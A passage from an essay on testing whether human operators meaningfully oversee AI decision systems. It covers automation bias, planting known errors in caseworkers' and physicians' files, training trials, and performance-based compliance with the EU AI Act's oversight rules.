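Other studies also suggest that expertise helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, those at a higher level of training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). But the study was very small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of scans. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists four studies that found no automation bias, and all four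 had experts doing tasks that matched their real work. Several of the studies that did find it used paid online workers, who judged matters they had no stake in or knowledge of. Experts doing their own job have both more knowledge and more reason to care, so these studies can't separate the effects of the two.

Operators also have to keep practicing their skills, which may fade when software does most of the work. An agency could check for this by giving caseworkers closed cases every few months, without the system's output, and comparing their answers with what later proved true. Falling scores would show that they needed more practice without the system.

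One objection is that expertise loses its value once the system is better than any expert. If software reads mammograms more accurately than the best radiologist, the radiologist will usually be wrong when the two disagree. The hospital might then need someone with less expertise, who can notice obvious failures such as the software processing the wrong patient's scan. That could be sensible, but the hospital shouldn't tell patients that an expert has checked the diagnosis.

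Operators also need to know the system, mainly so that they know where to look for errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 fraud flags are wrong, that 16 of these are among the 20 flags based on a name match alone, and that a caseworker has time to check 20 files properly. A caseworker who knows only that the model sometimes makes mistakes has to choose files at random and will check about four of the wrong flags. One who knows about the problem with name matches can choose those 20 files and check 16 of the wrong flags.

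In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. A person may know that language models invent facts and still not catch an invented fact in their own work under time pressure. Yet most measures of AI literacy rely on self-report. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 scales, only three of which tested performance.

A better test would give caseworkers 30 files with the system's output and ask which five they would check first. If six of the 30 outputs are wrong, someone choosing at random will pick one of them on average. A caseworker who regularly picks three or four knows something useful about the system.

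Knowing about a model's errors can also do harm. A caseworker who hears that flags on older claimants are often wrong may start dismissing those flags without checking them, even when the claimant is dishonest. DWP avoids this by not telling its staff about the model. A less drastic solution is to tell caseworkers what causes the errors instead of which claimants they affect. Advice such as "Check the date of birth whenever the flag is based on a name match" applies equally to everyone. The advice will need replacing when the developer updates the model, because an update can fix old errors and introduce new ones.

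### Judging first and giving reasons

Where possible, operators should form their own view before they see the system's output. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who first sees a high risk score becomes more aware of the evidence that supports it. In the double-reading study, potential jurors gave radiologists credit for judging first, but a hospital also needs to know whether judging first leads to better decisions.

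It could find out by recording first and final answers on test cases. Suppose a radiologist's first answer differs from the software's on 100 scans, and the software is right about 60 of them. After seeing its answers, the radiologist switches on 45 of those 60 scans, and on only ten of the 40 where the software is wrong:

correct final answers = 45 + 30 = 75

The radiologist alone would have been right on 40 of these scans and the software alone on 60, so the radiologist is using the software well. Another radiologist who switched to the software's answer in half of the cases, regardless of who was right, would get 50 correct, fewer than the software alone.

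Having operators judge a case before they see the system's output takes time and isn't always feasible. A caseworker who receives only flagged files knows what the system concluded as soon as a file arrives. A doctor can't form a useful first view when the software relies on patterns people can't see. One compromise is to have operators judge first in a random tenth of cases. This would show how much the output influences them, but it would protect only the people in that tenth.

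Another approach has humans judge only some cases. In conformal prediction, the system produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set contains one answer, and a human chooses if it contains several. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But with a 95% guarantee, the right answer can still be missing from one set in 20, and when such a set contains only one answer, no human sees the mistake.

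Operators also need to be able to explain a decision in enough detail for the affected person to dispute it, for instance by naming the savings account that led to a refusal.

An agency could test whether a caseworker understands a case by hiding the system's output and asking the caseworker to explain one of last week's decisions from the file. A colleague who hasn't seen the output would then say whether the file supports the explanation. Peh and colleagues likewise propose measuring a person's own understanding with the AI switched off. Such tests will become more important as chatbots write more of an agency's letters, because a well-written letter no longer shows that its sender understood the case.

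If a test does let people use AI, some will simply hand in the AI's answer. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut the "AI floor", c. If a person's chance of succeeding at a task is P, the floor reduces the information that the task provides about that person's skill to this fraction:

1 − c / P

Suppose the AI's explanation passes 60% of the time and a caseworker would pass 80% of the time. The fraction is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, so the agency would need about four times as many tasks to measure the caseworker's skill as precisely as it could if the AI always failed. The formula assumes that people who lack the skill fall back on the AI's answer. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial-style standard of this kind, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their product.

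Demanding too much explanation from operators would be a mistake, since Sterz and colleagues warn that operators who can't think of a good justification may let a bad output stand. A hospital should therefore accept a modest reason, such as "I looked at this area twice and see no bleeding".

### Authority and time

Authority and time depend on the deployer more than on the operator, but without them, meeting the other requirements achieves little. A caseworker with excellent judgement can't help a claimant if every available option stops the payment.

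To check whether caseworkers really have authority, an agency can track how many of their overrides take effect, how quickly, and whether the caseworkers who made them get worse appraisals. If managers reverse nine overrides in ten, the caseworkers are advising rather than deciding, and the agency should tell claimants so.

The effect of time is also easy to test. The agency could give caseworkers 20 minutes for each test file, then seven minutes for each file in a similar set. If they catch 70% of the errors in 20 minutes but only 30% in seven, the schedule accounts for the difference, and training is unlikely to recover much of it.

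Giving operators more authority may also lead to more bad overrides. Kentucky's judges, for example, used their discretion in ways that increased racial disparities. An agency could have a second person review overrides, along with a random sample of cases where the operator agreed with the system, so that operators don't agree just to avoid review.

Having enough time also doesn't guarantee attention. Faas and colleagues report that the university tutors disliked the repetition of reviewing AI conversations but found their workload mostly tolerable and had a good deal of freedom in how they did the work. A feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying work could make people more motivated to do it well. That seems plausible, but a caseworker can enjoy the job and still miss errors, so the agency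 has to measure the errors as well.

### Planting errors among the files

An agency could test most of these requirements together by planting known errors in a caseworker's ordinary work. It would take closed cases whose correct outcome is now clear, perhaps because an appeal settled it, and change the identifying details. It would then attach a wrong output to some of them, such as a fraud flag based on a stranger's savings. The caseworker would know that some files are tests, but not which ones. The software would prevent decisions on test files from affecting anyone's payments.

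Suppose the agency mixes 200 test files into a caseworker's work, and the system's output is wrong in 40 of them. The caseworker catches 26 of the 40 errors (65%) and wrongly overrides eight of the 160 correct outputs (5%). That looks impressive, because the caseworker's review cuts the number of wrong final decisions from 40 to 22.

However, the test files contained far more errors than the caseworker's ordinary files probably do. If the caseworker catches and creates errors at the same rates in real work, 1,000 cases would turn out like this:

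| System's real error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 130 | 40 | 110 |
| 10% | 100 | 65 | 45 | 80 |
| 5% | 50 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 65 |
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 49 | 56 |

The same performance nearly halves the number of errors in the first row and nearly triples it in the last. An agency therefore can't set a pass mark until it knows how often the system is wrong in practice. It can estimate this by having experts re-examine a random sample of real cases.

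The table also shows why the agency has to score both catches and false overrides. A caseworker who approves everything would make the right decision on 80% of the test files without reading any of them, while one who overrides everything would catch every planted error.

Even 200 files give only a rough result for one person. The 95% confidence interval for this caseworker's catch rate runs from about 50% to 78%, and for the false-override rate from about 3% to 10%. With a real error rate of 5%, the break-even false-override rate is 3.4%, so the agency can't tell from the test whether this caseworker's reviews help or harm. If ten similar caseworkers averaged the same results, the interval for false overrides would narrow to roughly 4% to 6%, and the agency could be fairly confident that its review process was adding errors. The test is therefore better for judging a review process than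 for ranking staff, and managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a few missed files.

At 60 files a day, a caseworker would need a little over three working days to review 200 test files, or about 1.5% of a working year. That is a significant amount of time, but it is small for an agency that tells the public its caseworkers catch mistakes.

The agency should list in advance the errors that no competent caseworker would miss and score them separately, because a high overall score can hide them. Peh and colleagues describe practical exams in which many medical students with high overall marks missed steps essential to patient safety. Similarly, a caseworker could catch most errors but still approve a flag that stops a dying claimant's payments because of a stranger's bank account.

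Planted errors have limits. Caseworkers who learn to recognise the test files may take more care over them than over real ones. The agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and the most harmful kinds may be ones nobody has noticed yet. The method also requires cases with a right answer, such as whether savings belong to a claimant, so it can't test judgments such as whether an applicant deserves a university place. For those, the agency could instead plant pairs of files that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the operator treats them alike.

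### Whether training works

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that used planted errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half's recommendations contained no planted errors.

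Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, although they didn't have to.

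These physicians were still misled by bad advice after twenty hours of training. We can't tell whether the training helped, because everyone in the trial had received it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether physicians who saw flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

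Two related trials also leave the effect of training unmeasured, because all their participants were trained. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* studied 72 to test a nudge meant to help them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some physicians to receive it later and test them before they do.

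Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose untrained operators catch 40% of planted errors and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55%. At the usual 5% threshold, they would need about this many planted errors per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

If each operator reviewed ten planted errors, the study would need 17 operators per group, or perhaps twice as many because some people are consistently better than others. The researchers would also have to measure false overrides, because a course that only made operators more suspicious would also raise the catch rate.

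The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become better at noticing a system's errors when their training includes such errors, though they acknowledge that the evidence on training is inconsistent overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. A caseworker would learn more about where the agency's own model goes wrong by working through 50 of its real mistakes than by attending a lecture on people's tendency to overlook automated errors.

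### What a certificate proves

Formal training may therefore increase trust without improving performance. Kirchberger's participants said it mattered to them to *know* that a doctor had been trained, which they could learn from a certificate on the wall. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial could have displayed one, and a patient who saw it might have stopped asking questions when they would have been most useful.

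A certificate can also protect the organisation that pays for it. After a harmful mistake, a hospital could point out that the doctor had attended a course on automation bias and should have known better. If the course didn't help doctors catch errors, it would have made the doctor easier to blame without making patients safer.

Operators still need training to learn what a score means and how to reverse it. But a certificate should record what its holder can do. It could state the share of planted errors the operator caught, the share of correct outputs they wrongly changed, the version of the software and the date. It should expire when any of these is out of date. Because individual results are imprecise, a hospital might do better to publish the rates for a whole department.

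Regulators face the same choice between records of training and evidence of performance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The other is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correctly override bad outputs.

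Checklists take little effort, but an organisation can complete one and still have ineffective oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports a similar problem with Article 26(2), where teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight but not whether they are competent to do it.

Measuring performance takes time and people who know how to run experiments, and results from one hospital may not apply to another. It is also unclear when an organisation should repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some aims of the law have no agreed measure. Langer and colleagues note, for example, that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant,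 especially if the organisation explains its choices only afterwards.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by turning to experiments when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, all 44 physicians would have passed a check on whether they had completed the training. Regulators would do better to choose some organisations at random for performance tests, regardless of their paperwork, and to concentrate on systems that affect many people or can do serious harm.

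Small organisations would need help, because a family practice with three doctors can't design an experiment and has too few doctors to produce a reliable result. The developer or the national health service could build one set of test cases for each widely used tool, keep the answers secret, and let every practice use it. Pooling the results would show which errors doctors in general tend to miss, so the developer could change the software instead of expecting thousands of doctors to be more careful.
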